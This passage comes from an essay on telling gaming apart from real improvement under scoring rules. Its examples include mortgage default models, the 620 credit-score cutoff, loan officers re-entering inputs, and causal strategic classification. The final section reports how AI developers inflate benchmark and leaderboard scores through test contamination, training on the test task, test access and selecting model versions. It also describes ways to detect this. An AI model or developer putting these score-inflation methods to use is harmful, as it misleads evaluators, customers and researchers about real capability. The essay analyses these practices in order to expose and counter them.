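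The model's errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios, for whom soft information should matter most. From 2003 on, the model also did worse on low-documentation loans than on fully documented ones. Its performance on the two groups did not differ significantly in 2001 and 2002, which fits the theory less well.

### Falling house prices and other explanations

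House prices are the obvious alternative explanation, since a borrower in trouble can usually sell a home that has gained value. Rajan and colleagues first gave the model more recent data by refitting it for each year's loans on all earlier years. They then added the change in each state's house prices over the two years after the loan, which no lender could have known in advance. The table shows how far predicted defaults still fell short of actual defaults, in percentage points.

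| Loans made in | Fitted on 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted with later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Compared with the refitted model, 59 percent of the error remained for 2005 loans and 40 percent for 2006 loans. House prices also do little to explain the earlier errors. The model had already underpredicted defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, but the national Case–Shiller index did not fall below its level from two years earlier until August 2007.

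Even so, the adjustment probably understates the role of house prices. State averages hide steep local falls, and the model was fitted mostly on years of rising prices, which provide little evidence of how a fall affects defaults. Rajan and colleagues also accept that securitisation and house prices may have worsened each other's effects, but they did not try to measure this.

A placebo test used models fitted on the preceding years, when securitisation was still low, to predict defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000. The average error was not significantly different from zero and did not vary systematically with credit score or loan-to-value ratio. So the method does not always underpredict defaults. But the test cannot separate the effect of securitisation from the effects of everything else that changed after 2000.

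Another possible explanation is that borrowers had inflated their credit scores, for example by paying to be added to a stranger's credit card account. A temporary boost should fade soon after the loan, so Rajan and colleagues used a second dataset that tracked scores over time. Borrowers who started with high scores were more likely to see them fall within a year, but the default model worked best for this group. Scores also fell equally often for borrowers with low and full documentation. Borrowers may well have gamed their scores, but this does not explain where the model failed.

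Default models have also failed without much private securitisation. In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) tested the standard logistic model and machine learning methods on millions of mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including prime loans and loans that lenders kept. The accuracy of both deteriorated rapidly on loans from outside the years used to fit them, even after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. They attribute this to shifts over time in the link between the data on an application and the later events that defaults depend on, such as changes in house prices and household finances.

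A default model's failure is therefore weak evidence that anyone exploited it. The details give stronger support for Rajan and colleagues' account, especially the narrowing spread of interest rates among low-score borrowers, which general instability would not be expected to cause. Securitisation probably caused some of the underprediction of defaults, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

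The two explanations lead to different advice about data. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history may make a model worse, because the history mixes loans made under different incentives. Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting on data from both good and bad economic conditions generally made logistic models more stable but did little for a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. Both could be right, since a longer history helps with economic cycles but does not show how lenders will respond to a new incentive.

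The rating agencies do not seem to have anticipated the problem. If they had, pools with larger prediction errors should have had larger shares of lower-rated tranches to protect the AAA investors. Rajan and colleagues found at best a weak relationship between the two. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent.

### The dispute over the 620 cutoff

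Keys and colleagues looked for cleaner evidence around a single credit score. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, cautioned against lending to people with FICO scores below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted the same rule of thumb, which made a loan easier to sell at 620 than at 619. Borrowers on either side of the cutoff are almost identical on paper. If those just above it default more, lenders have probably checked them less carefully.

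The study covers more than a million securitised loans from 2001 to 2006. There were about twice as many low-documentation loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have been very slightly safer, but their default rate was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher, compared with an average default rate of 5 percent. The number of fully documented loans jumped at 600 instead, with no significant gap in defaults there. This fits the idea that a lender's private checks matter less when documents already show a borrower's income and assets.

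In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, Bubb and Kaufman (2011) object that the main data covered only loans that lenders had sold. Suppose lenders make 100 loans at a credit score of 619 and 200 at 620, and sell 90 percent of each. The number sold doubles from 90 to 180, but lenders are no more likely to sell any particular loan. Using data that included the loans lenders kept, Bubb and Kaufman found that defaults jumped at 620 while the share of loans sold did not.

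One explanation is that lenders adopted the 620 cutoff because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told them to in their underwriting rules. Borrowers with a score of 619 had to pass a stricter review, so those who got loans were better risks than their scores suggested. Under this explanation, the gap in defaults would exist even if no private investor cared about 620.

Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had pooled two separate markets, loans for the government-sponsored companies and loans for private investors, and that this hid a jump in the share sold to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman then showed that the markets overlapped. In their sample of 2003–2007 loans small enough for the companies to buy, 18 percent had belonged to both kinds of owner at different times. They also found the cutoff in loans from 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed.

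In the reply's data from a single lender, the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from a base of over 90 percent. The default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12 percent. Bubb and Kaufman find it implausible that such a small change in the chance of a sale could cause such a large rise in defaults, and their objection is persuasive.

The two sides also interpret a natural experiment differently. Georgia and New Jersey passed laws against predatory lending that, according to Keys and colleagues, affected how easily lenders could sell loans on either side of 620. The gaps at 620 shrank while the laws were in force and returned soon after their repeal. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the laws also aimed to reduce defaults directly. For example, Georgia's law required lenders to certify that borrowers had received counselling before taking certain loans.

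Bubb and Kaufman's published paper, *Securitization and moral hazard*, concludes that researchers cannot use credit score cutoffs to learn whether securitisation made lenders careless. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) had examined prime and subprime loans, including ones that banks kept. It still found that securitisation affected low-documentation subprime lending, through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

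The evidence from the 620 cutoff is too contested to show that selling loans caused lax checks. But both sides agree that lenders checked applicants just below 620 more carefully, which is enough to change what a score means. Among people who got these loans, those with a score of 621 were riskier than those with a score of 619.

### Loan officers who try again

A bank can respond to these problems by removing all judgement from lending. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied a major European bank that had done this for consumer loans. Its software rated each applicant from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) using only hard information, and automatically rejected anyone rated worse than a cutoff. Loan officers could not override the result, but they could change the inputs and request a new rating.

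Officers had good reason to do so, because they could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their fixed salary that depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on defaults. In January 2009, the bank tightened the cutoff from 14 to 11 and left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Applications with an initial rating of 12 had previously passed and averaged 1.93 scoring attempts. After the change, a 12 failed, and the average rose to 2.76. For initial ratings of 11 or better, which passed under both rules, the number of attempts hardly changed.

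In May 2009, one officer entered a customer's details several times for a €4,000 loan. The first entry, with €23,000 of liabilities and a monthly income of €1,900, produced a rating of 12. Raising the income to €1,950 did not help. Cutting the liabilities to €10,000 brought the rating to 11, a pass. The officer then tried €19,000, got another 12, went back to €10,000 and made the loan. The last four attempts took less than two minutes.

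Across 242,011 applications, about 16 percent of those that failed at first had passed by the final attempt. Officers may sometimes have been correcting honest mistakes, so Berg and colleagues compared default rates. Among loans whose final rating was exactly at the cutoff of 11, 7.83 percent of those with one or two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 10.11 percent of those with more. Under the old cutoff of 14, the figures were 7.09 and 12.15 percent. Default rates did not differ significantly in the other rating classes, where an extra attempt could not turn a rejection into a loan. The initial rating predicted default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not, so the revisions seem to have added little information.

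In the published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) report that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. They estimate that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity (its profit relative to shareholders' capital) by 1.5 percentage points.

Everyone at that bank had volume incentives, so the study cannot show what the same officers would have done on a fixed salary. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) examines a company that tested this in a controlled experiment. When the company moved loan officers from fixed salaries to volume-based pay, they made 31 percent more loans, the loans were 15 percent larger, and the default rate rose by 28 percent.

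### Why checking the inputs is not enough

An intermediary can mislead an evaluator by supplying false inputs, by making repeated attempts, or by choosing borrowers who are worse than their accurate inputs suggest. An audit, which compares recorded inputs with documents, works best against false inputs. It would have caught many of the exaggerated incomes on low-documentation mortgages, for example. False claims about whether the borrower would live in the home could also mislead whoever later bought the loan. Jiang and colleagues identify lenders' heavy reliance on brokers and other outside firms to find borrowers as one of the two fundamental causes of the high delinquency rates they studied.

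An audit catches false entries more easily than omissions, because a loan officer who invents €10,000 of savings needs a bank statement to support them but needs no document to leave out a €10,000 debt. In Berg and colleagues' data, reductions in recorded liabilities and costs predicted default.

Repeated attempts can mislead the evaluator even if every entry is defensible. A loan officer could reasonably count or omit a loan Ben shares with his sister, or a card balance he will pay off on Friday. If each defensible version of an application independently has a 20 percent chance of getting a weak applicant over the cutoff, an officer who tries five versions has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An auditor who examines the successful version will find nothing false. An AI developer that tests many versions of a model and submits only the best has a similar advantage.

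The evaluator can't spot this without knowing how many attempts there were. The European bank's official systems kept only the last one. A separate risk management system happened to keep them all, but the bank had rarely used it, and most officers did not know it existed. The bank audited a random sample of files, but an auditor working from the official record would have seen only one attempt where there had been five.

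When the intermediary exploits selection, all the inputs are true. In the earlier example, the lender stops checking and the default rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent, yet an auditor who goes through every file finds correct scores and incomes. Better documentation can narrow the problem by turning soft information into hard information, and the default model made smaller errors on fully documented loans. But the lender can still ignore whatever remains unreported. The evaluator may learn this only from the defaults, after it has bought two more years of loans.

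The same weakness affects banks' own risk models. Under the Basel II rules, the capital a bank must hold depends partly on predicted default rates, which may come from rating agencies or from the bank's internal models. When the bank uses its own models, the regulator is evaluating a party that helps build its own scoring rule. Rajan and colleagues warn that lenders' behaviour can undermine any fixed rule of this kind. Ratings can also mislead a regulator when only the bank's employees are gaming them. At the European bank, loans rated 11 had a default rate of about 8 percent if the officer had needed one or two attempts and about 10 percent if the officer had needed more. A capital rule that used only the final rating would treat both groups of loans as equally safe.

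## Telling gaming from genuine improvement

Suppose two borrowers' credit scores rise by 40 points in the same month. One has paid off a car loan, and the other has paid to become an authorized user on a stranger's credit card. The lender sees the same increase for both. To tell them apart, the lender would have to know how each borrower's action affected their chance of repaying.

### The causal test

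An action is improvement to the extent that taking it changes the target, and gaming to the extent that only the score moves. The test compares what happens after the action with what would have happened to the same person without it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, set this out with causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that changing one quantity changes another. A small diagram for Ana might look like this:

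total debt → repayment

total debt → reported card balance → score

In past data, people with low reported balances repay more often, because both depend on total debt. An *intervention* sets one quantity, overriding whatever normally determines it, and its effects follow only the direction of the arrows. If Ana pays off $3,000, she intervenes on her total debt, so her reported balance falls and her chance of repaying rises. If she moves the $3,000 to a lender that doesn't report to the credit bureau, she intervenes only on the reported balance. Her score rises as much as if she had paid off the debt, but her chance of repaying doesn't change, because no arrow leads from the reported balance to repayment. Total debt is a *causal feature*, assuming the lender can measure it, and the reported balance is a *proxy feature*, which is correlated with the target but doesn't affect it.

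Past data often cannot show the direction of cause and effect. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or better programmers may contribute more. The correlation could be the same in both cases, but applicants who start contributing in response to the rule would become more skilled only in the first. Miller and colleagues prove that any method that can always find a rule that induces improvement, where one exists, could also be used to work out the direction of cause and effect. The evaluator therefore needs causal knowledge, for example from an experiment. Plausible guesses can be wrong. The paper cites evidence that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive.

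Many actions are partly gaming and partly improvement. Suppose that, before anyone tried to raise their scores, 12 percent of borrowers with a score of 640 defaulted, and the rate fell by one percentage point for every ten points of score. A lender takes 20,000 borrowers with a score of 640 and tells a random half of them how to raise it. The informed half reach 680 and the others stay at 640. Over the next two years, 12 percent of the uninformed borrowers default, compared with 11 percent of the informed ones. A default rate of 11 percent matches a score of 650 on the old scale, so 10 of the 40 points reflect improvement and the other 30 reflect gaming. A lender that applied the old scale to the new scores would expect 800 defaults among the 10,000 informed borrowers and get 1,100.

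The random choice matters because people who volunteer to work on their scores may already be more careful with money. If volunteers defaulted at a rate of 9 percent, the lender could easily attribute that rate to the steps they took to raise their scores, when it was really due to their caution.

Miller and colleagues' own definition is coarser. They say that a rule incentivises improvement if it raises the target on average, and gaming if it does not. The lender's advice would count as improvement, even though three-quarters of the gain in score reflects no change in the target. They also show that a rule based only on a proxy can induce improvement if the easiest way to move the proxy is to change something that affects the target. For example, if no unreported lender will take Ana's debt, she has to pay it off to raise her score.

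### When a scoring rule can induce studying

An evaluator usually sees only features, while people choose actions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can still lead people to choose the action the evaluator wants. In their main example, a student has a fixed amount of effort to divide between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework answers. The teacher sees only the test score T and the homework score W:

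T = f(3 × cheating + 2 × studying)

W = g(3 × copying + 2 × studying)

The functions f and g always increase with effort, though each extra unit may add less. In the simplest case, each unit of effort adds a fixed number of points. The table shows what one hour adds to the student's grade under two grading schemes.

| One hour of | Test points | Homework points | Grade if only the test counts | Grade if each counts half |
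|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

The student cheats if only the test counts, but she studies if the two scores count equally, even though studying is the slower way to raise either score alone. In this simple case, she studies whenever the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds.

In general, whether any set of weights can make studying the best choice depends on how long the student would need to match an hour of studying by cheating and copying. Getting the same two test points by cheating takes her 40 minutes, and copying two points' worth of homework takes another 40. The total is 80 minutes, which is longer than the hour of studying, so some set of weights will make studying the best choice. If studying earned only one point on each score, matching it would take 40 minutes,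 and she could use the spare 20 minutes to raise both scores further.

In that second case, no grading scheme can induce her to study as long as it is *monotone*, meaning that higher scores never lower the grade. A more complicated formula doesn't help, because the student can do better on both inputs by cheating. In the first case, where no replacement takes less effort, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the teacher can always find fixed weights that work. They do this by finding weights under which no other use of an hour raises the grade more than studying. A weighted sum is therefore enough whenever any monotone rule would work. The right weights depend on f, g and the student's total effort, but such weights exist whatever those are.

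The teacher has to know these rates, and they may differ between students. Suppose one student gains 5 points an hour by cheating on the test and 2.5 by copying homework, while studying still earns her 2 points on each. She will study only if the test's weight is between 20 and 40 percent. A classmate whose cheating and copying rates are reversed will study only if it is between 60 and 80 percent, so no single weighting works for both. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who do not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect the features.

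In credit, adding features works only if the honest action improves several of them for less money or effort than gaming does. One piggybacking purchase can improve the length of a credit history, the payment record and the share of credit in use, so a lender that spread its weights across those three features would still reward it.

### What happened when borrowers saw their scores

Scores can lead to real improvement. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) describes a field experiment with 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, a US student-loan company. In June 2015, the company began showing customers their FICO scores on its website, along with two reasons for the score. It sent quarterly emails about the availability of the scores, but without the scores themselves, to a randomly chosen group of roughly 90 percent of the customers in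 the experiment. The rest received no such emails.

After a year, the emails had raised the share of customers who had looked at their score by 8 percentage points. In the group without emails, 17.5 percent had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. The emails reduced this share by 0.7 percentage points and raised the average score by 0.7 points. These averages include many customers who never opened an email. Among people who looked at their score because of the emails, Homonoff and colleagues estimate that the share with late payments fell by 9 percentage points and scores rose by 8.2 points. This estimate assumes that the emails worked only through the score page.

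Paying on time raises a FICO score and is also very close to what lenders want to know. Homonoff and colleagues found little sign of more cosmetic changes. The share of available credit that customers used did not change significantly, and a tiny increase in their number of credit cards was no longer significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. Most of the gain therefore looks like genuine improvement.

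A survey suggests why people changed their behaviour. Customers who got the emails were less likely to overestimate their scores. They were no better at saying which habits help a score, but most people already knew those habits. Only 3,511 customers answered, so this is weaker evidence than the payment records.

The experiment changed what people were told about a score, but not its formula or how lenders used it, so it cannot show how they would have reacted to a larger reward for each extra point. Homonoff and colleagues also could not see income, savings or bills that never reach a credit bureau, so some customers may have paid their lenders on time by neglecting something else.

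### Models in which people can do both

In newer models of strategic classification, people can choose between gaming and improvement, and their choice appears to depend on how far they are from the cutoff and how long the benefits of honest effort last.

*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who can manipulate, improve or do nothing. Improvement costs more than manipulation but tends to raise the score further, and the result of either is uncertain. Suppose acceptance is worth 1. Manipulation costs 0.1 and adds 0 to 20 points, while improvement costs 0.4 and adds 20 to 40, with every amount in each range equally likely. Someone 2 points short has a 90 percent chance of passing by manipulation, for an expected net gain of 0.8. Improvement would guarantee a pass, but the net gain would be only 0.6. The table shows the best choice for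 people at four starting scores.

| Starting score | Cutoff of 100 | Cutoff of 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | Passes without acting | Manipulates |
| 98 | Manipulates | Improves |
| 85 | Improves | Improves |
| 75 | Improves | Gives up |

Raising the cutoff leads one manipulator to improve instead, but it also discourages one person and leads another to manipulate who didn't need to before. The overall effect depends on how many people start at each level. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that, under their assumptions about these numbers, a firm that anticipates these responses sets a higher cutoff. Unqualified people then manipulate less and qualified people manipulate more. Improvement also increases in both groups if it is easy enough. If it is too hard, everyone who tries to raise their score does so by manipulating.

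Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, add time. With a single test and a single score, nobody improves if gaming is the cheaper way to gain a point. Kleinberg and Raghavan's student escapes this because studying raises two scores at once. In Huang and colleagues' model, people take a series of tests that can promote or demote them, and some of what they learn for one test remains for the next. If a person keeps a share r of her skill each period and values next period's costs at a fraction p of today's, the long-run cost of improvement is

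(1 − p × r) × the cost of improvement today

Suppose gaining a point costs 5 by improvement and 2 by gaming. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the long-run cost of improvement is 1.4, which is less than the cost of gaming, so the right cutoffs can induce people to improve. If people keep only half of their skill (r = 0.5), the long-run cost is 2.75, and no choice of cutoffs can induce them to improve. Even at 1.4, a badly chosen cutoff can lead to gaming. But Huang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a well-designed series of rising cutoffs can bring people to any level through honest effort alone.

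This result assumes that gaming has no lasting effect, so people must repeat it for every test. This assumption is reasonable for cheating in an exam but less so for a rented credit card history, which helps for as long as the account stays on the buyer's record.

*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model in which a single action can change both the score and the outcome. The researchers simulated responses to several scoring rules using FICO's data on home-equity credit lines. A standard rule led 141 people in the test data to change their features, and 35 of them went from a bad outcome to a good one. A rule designed with improvement in mind led 92 people to change and 47 to improve.

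Those outcomes come from an assumption that someone who acquires a new feature value becomes as good a risk as the people who already had it. Under that assumption, renting a card history would make a borrower as safe as someone who had earned one. If some of the features are proxies, the simulation will overstate improvement. Shrivastava and colleagues leave separating improvement from gaming to future work. The models that do separate the two require knowing which actions improve the target, so a lender would need to find that out before using them.

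### Why the line is hard to draw

Scores and outcomes often move at different times. *Nudging credit scores in the field*, a US experiment with text-message reminders, found that people with middling scores paid more reliably but did not get higher scores, possibly because on-time payments take longer to affect a score than missed ones. An evaluator who looked only at scores would have missed this improvement. Gaming, by contrast, raises the score at once, and the defaults may come two years later.

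Some actions also combine improvement with gaming. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, compare two ways to prepare for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Mathematics courses improve a student's reasoning, which raises both her research ability and her test score, while practising the test's maths sections may raise only the score. Plenty of preparation falls between the two. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who lists seven kinds of test preparation, from working more effectively to cheating. One is reallocation. If a teacher moves lessons from untested topics to tested ones, pupils learn more of what the test covers, but the score overstates how much they have learned in total.

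Honest people may also have to game just to get the result they deserve. In the earlier school example, the school wants to admit families with 100 books at home, a book costs 0.04, and a place is worth 2. The school would have to announce a cutoff of 149 to keep out families who buy their way in. A qualified family with 120 books must then spend 1.16 on 29 more books it won't read. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted the *social burden*. They note that creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to raise their scores.

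Under broad assumptions about how much effort gaming takes, Milli and colleagues prove that any rule more accurate than the best rule that ignores gaming also imposes a higher social burden. The evaluator can gain accuracy only by raising the bar, which makes qualified people work harder to be accepted. The burden can fall hardest on disadvantaged groups, and the gap between groups widens as the evaluator becomes more accurate. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that equal acceptance rates among qualified people in each group do not guarantee a small gap, because one group may have needed more effort to be accepted. This effort is entirely wasted only if it improves nothing. If the school asked for reading skills instead of books, the higher bar might lead some children to read better.

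The causal test classifies the family with 120 books as gaming, although its purchases lead the school to the right decision. It also classifies a borrower as gaming if she gets a credit bureau to delete a debt that was never hers. Her chance of repaying stays the same, but her new, higher score is more accurate. The test measures changes, so it cannot show whether the starting score was fair.

The word "gaming" sounds like an accusation, and Miller and colleagues point out that people usually judge good and bad from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite work by Jenna Burrell and others, who argue that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how an algorithm treats them. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe an example from the writer Virginia Eubanks. If a child-welfare agency's risk score counts a family's past use of public services, parents may avoid food aid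 or public housing so that they don't look dangerous. This improves their score but may leave their children worse off, and it would be odd to blame the parents.

### Three observable signs

An evaluator can rarely see what a person would have done without the score, but three kinds of evidence help.

*Later outcomes* are the most direct way to tell gaming from improvement. A lender can take everyone who now scores 680 and compare those who recently rose from 640 with those who have been at 680 for years. If the recent risers default more, part of their gain probably didn't reflect lower risk. At the European bank, loans that needed repeated attempts to pass did default more. The comparison is imperfect, since people who suddenly need a higher score may be in financial trouble for other reasons. A randomised trial avoids that problem, but the lender still has to wait to see who defaults.

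An evaluator can get an earlier answer by looking for *transfer to unrewarded measures*, meaning improvement on measures that depend on the target but do not count towards the score. A borrower who has become more reliable should also pay her rent on time, even if her landlord does not report payments to a credit bureau. A student who has learned mathematics should do well on an unfamiliar test, and an AI model with greater general ability should do better on tasks its developer did not prepare it for. Real but narrow progress may not carry over to a distant task, so the evaluator has to choose the measure carefully. The measure also has to stay unrewarded, because once lenders score rent payments, borrowers have a reason to manage those too.

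The third sign is *persistence after the reward ends*. A borrower who pays off her card only to pass a mortgage lender's check will soon be back in debt, while one who has changed her habits will not. Homonoff and colleagues came close to testing this when they stopped the emails to 37,393 customers after three quarters. A year later, these customers' late payments and scores did not differ significantly from those of people who still received the emails, so the effect did not depend on constant reminders. But a good score was still valuable to everyone in the experiment, so the reward never ended. In the main group, the effect on late payments had also shrunk after two years and was no longer statistically significant. Real improvement can fade too, as skills do without practice, so a decline is strong evidence of gaming only if it comes soon after the reward stops and is faster than ordinary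 forgetting or bad luck would explain.

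## How AI developers raise scores without better models

An AI developer acts as both borrower and broker. It can change the model being scored by training it further, and it chooses which version to submit and which results to publish. Benchmark designers, customers and the operators of *leaderboards* (public rankings of AI models) rarely see a model's training data or the versions the developer rejected, so they are in much the same position as investors who bought mortgages based on a credit score.

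Unlike a broker, who can't make Ana a safer borrower, a developer can always spend its time and computing power on building a better model. Whether it does depends on how much it gains from a higher score and how easily it can get one without improving the model.

### What a higher rank is worth

According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), rankings based on users' votes affect which model people choose and a company's publicity, funding and ultimately revenue. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI evaluation, describes how companies use benchmark results in marketing to attract customers and investors. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) lists downloads, citations and public trust as further benefits of high scores.

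It is harder to estimate what a higher rank is worth commercially. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) cites evidence that a model's rank correlates with commercial adoption, but a better model would win more customers even if nobody published a ranking. A developer deciding whether to game a leaderboard cares about how much extra business the same model would get from a higher rank. The cleanest way to measure this would be to compare the adoption of equally good models that were ranked differently by chance.

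### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks are also available. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, which is called *contamination*, the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions of a kind that a model can solve 60 percent of the time. If the model has memorised the answers to 100 of them, it gets those right along with 60 percent of the other 400, and scores 68 percent. The extra 8 points count as gaming even if the questions got into the training data by accident, because the model is no better at new questions.

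Paraphrased test questions can contaminate training data just as exact copies can. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that exploit shortcuts, cites research showing that paraphrases can slip past checks for matching text. Contamination can also come from datasets derived from a benchmark. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that models have often seen public coding tasks during training.

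A developer can search training data for overlaps with test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. But a search like this covers only the new training set. The underlying model may have been trained earlier on unsearched text that contained the same test items.

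Outsiders usually can't run even this check. *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that, for most models, no public figures show how much of the test material was in the training data. Third parties can't calculate these figures without access to that data.

An outsider can write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. In the example above, the model would score 60 percent on the new questions and 68 percent on the old ones. The new questions have to be equally difficult, since harder questions would also lower the score. One way to check this is to give both sets to models trained before the original benchmark came out. Those models can't have memorised the old questions, so if they also do worse on the new ones, the new ones are probably harder.

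How much contamination matters depends on how people use the scores. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used benchmark scores to adjust the price of AI services for model quality, then repeated the calculation without the benchmarks flagged for contamination. The ranking of the models hardly changed (an agreement of 0.998). But the estimated annual fall in quality-adjusted prices changed by 0.49 log points, which is large compared with the main estimate of 0.73 (about 52 percent a year).

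The ranking stays nearly the same, but the level of the scores is misleading, as when all borrowers inflate their credit scores by similar amounts. An economist who uses the scores to measure how quickly models are improving may therefore get a badly wrong answer. Even the ranking may be less reliable than the 0.998 agreement suggests, because a few close rivals at the top can change places while agreement across a wide range of models stays very high.

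### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark's type of question without using the benchmark's own questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this *training on the test task*. A school does something similar when it drills pupils on another exam board's papers.

Developers can raise benchmark scores through their choice of training text, without drilling a model on particular tasks. Some mixed instructions and example answers into the general text that a model learns from first. Google and Meta chose the mix of training text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing which mixes led to higher benchmark scores. More targeted preparation comes close to contamination. Branford and Kraft report a suspicion that some developers pick training examples that closely resemble the tasks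 in SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark, with an effect similar to memorisation.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect on 56 models from the first years of the language model boom. They used two of the most influential benchmarks of 2022–2024: MMLU, which tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. They fitted the following equation to the scores:

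accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computing power used to train the model, and c is the level of log C below which models score no better than random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models trained with the same computing power.

The newer models led by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved a lot, some from the level of guessing, while the newer ones improved little. The lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant.

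To check this explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to create such a lead themselves. They gave copies of older models the extra training and compared the copies with the originals. They then trained both groups further, which removed the difference.

| Lead, in percentage points | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal extra training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
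| Specially trained older models over the originals | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal extra training | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A further experiment makes memorised questions an unlikely explanation. It used ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks with four possible answers to each question. The usual method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answers as continuations of the question, without showing it the options as a list. Newer models had no significant lead when tested this way, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple-choice items in the style of MMLU. A model that had memorised the questions should have done better in both formats, so the newer models had probably just become better at multiple-choice tests.

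These models are now several generations old, so the figures don't measure the size of the effect today. The finding extended to five harder benchmarks and to 36 models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or chat. Some families of models looked much better than others only before the adjustment. Zhu's result does not contradict this, because Zhu removed only benchmarks flagged for contamination, and training on the test task can affect benchmarks whose questions never leaked.

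The newer models' lead was real in the sense that someone who used one as released to answer multiple-choice questions would have got more right answers. But it was misleading for a researcher who took it as evidence that developers had found better ways to turn computing power into general ability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues write that training on the test task "is not a malpractice", and they propose that evaluators routinely give every model the same preparation.

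### Access to the test

At the end of 2024, OpenAI promoted its o3 model partly on its results on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems that the research group Epoch AI had hired mathematicians to write. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and that the two organisations had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3 came out. They had also agreed, but only verbally, that OpenAI would not train the model on the problems. Branford and Kraft object that such a deal undermines the conditions for a trustworthy evaluation, though they don't claim that OpenAI broke its promise.

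A developer with access to the test questions can raise its model's score even if it keeps a promise not to train on them. Suppose it has ten versions of a model and picks the one that does best on the test. None of the questions enters the training data, so a search for contamination would find nothing. But the developer chose that version for its score on these questions, so it will probably do a little worse on new ones of the same kind. The developer can also see from the questions which topics to prepare for.

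### How many tasks a developer has to train on

Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of tasks, and a developer doesn't need to cheat on all of them to come first. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks the developer would have to train a model on. They assume that training on a task can move the model to first place on that task and doesn't affect its scores on the others.

How much a developer gains by training a model on a task's questions depends on how the leaderboard combines scores. Suppose 101 models compete on ten tasks. The leader scores 80 percent and beats all 100 rivals on every task. Another model scores 70 percent and beats 50 rivals on every task. Its developer can raise the model's score on a task to 100 percent by training it on that task's questions.

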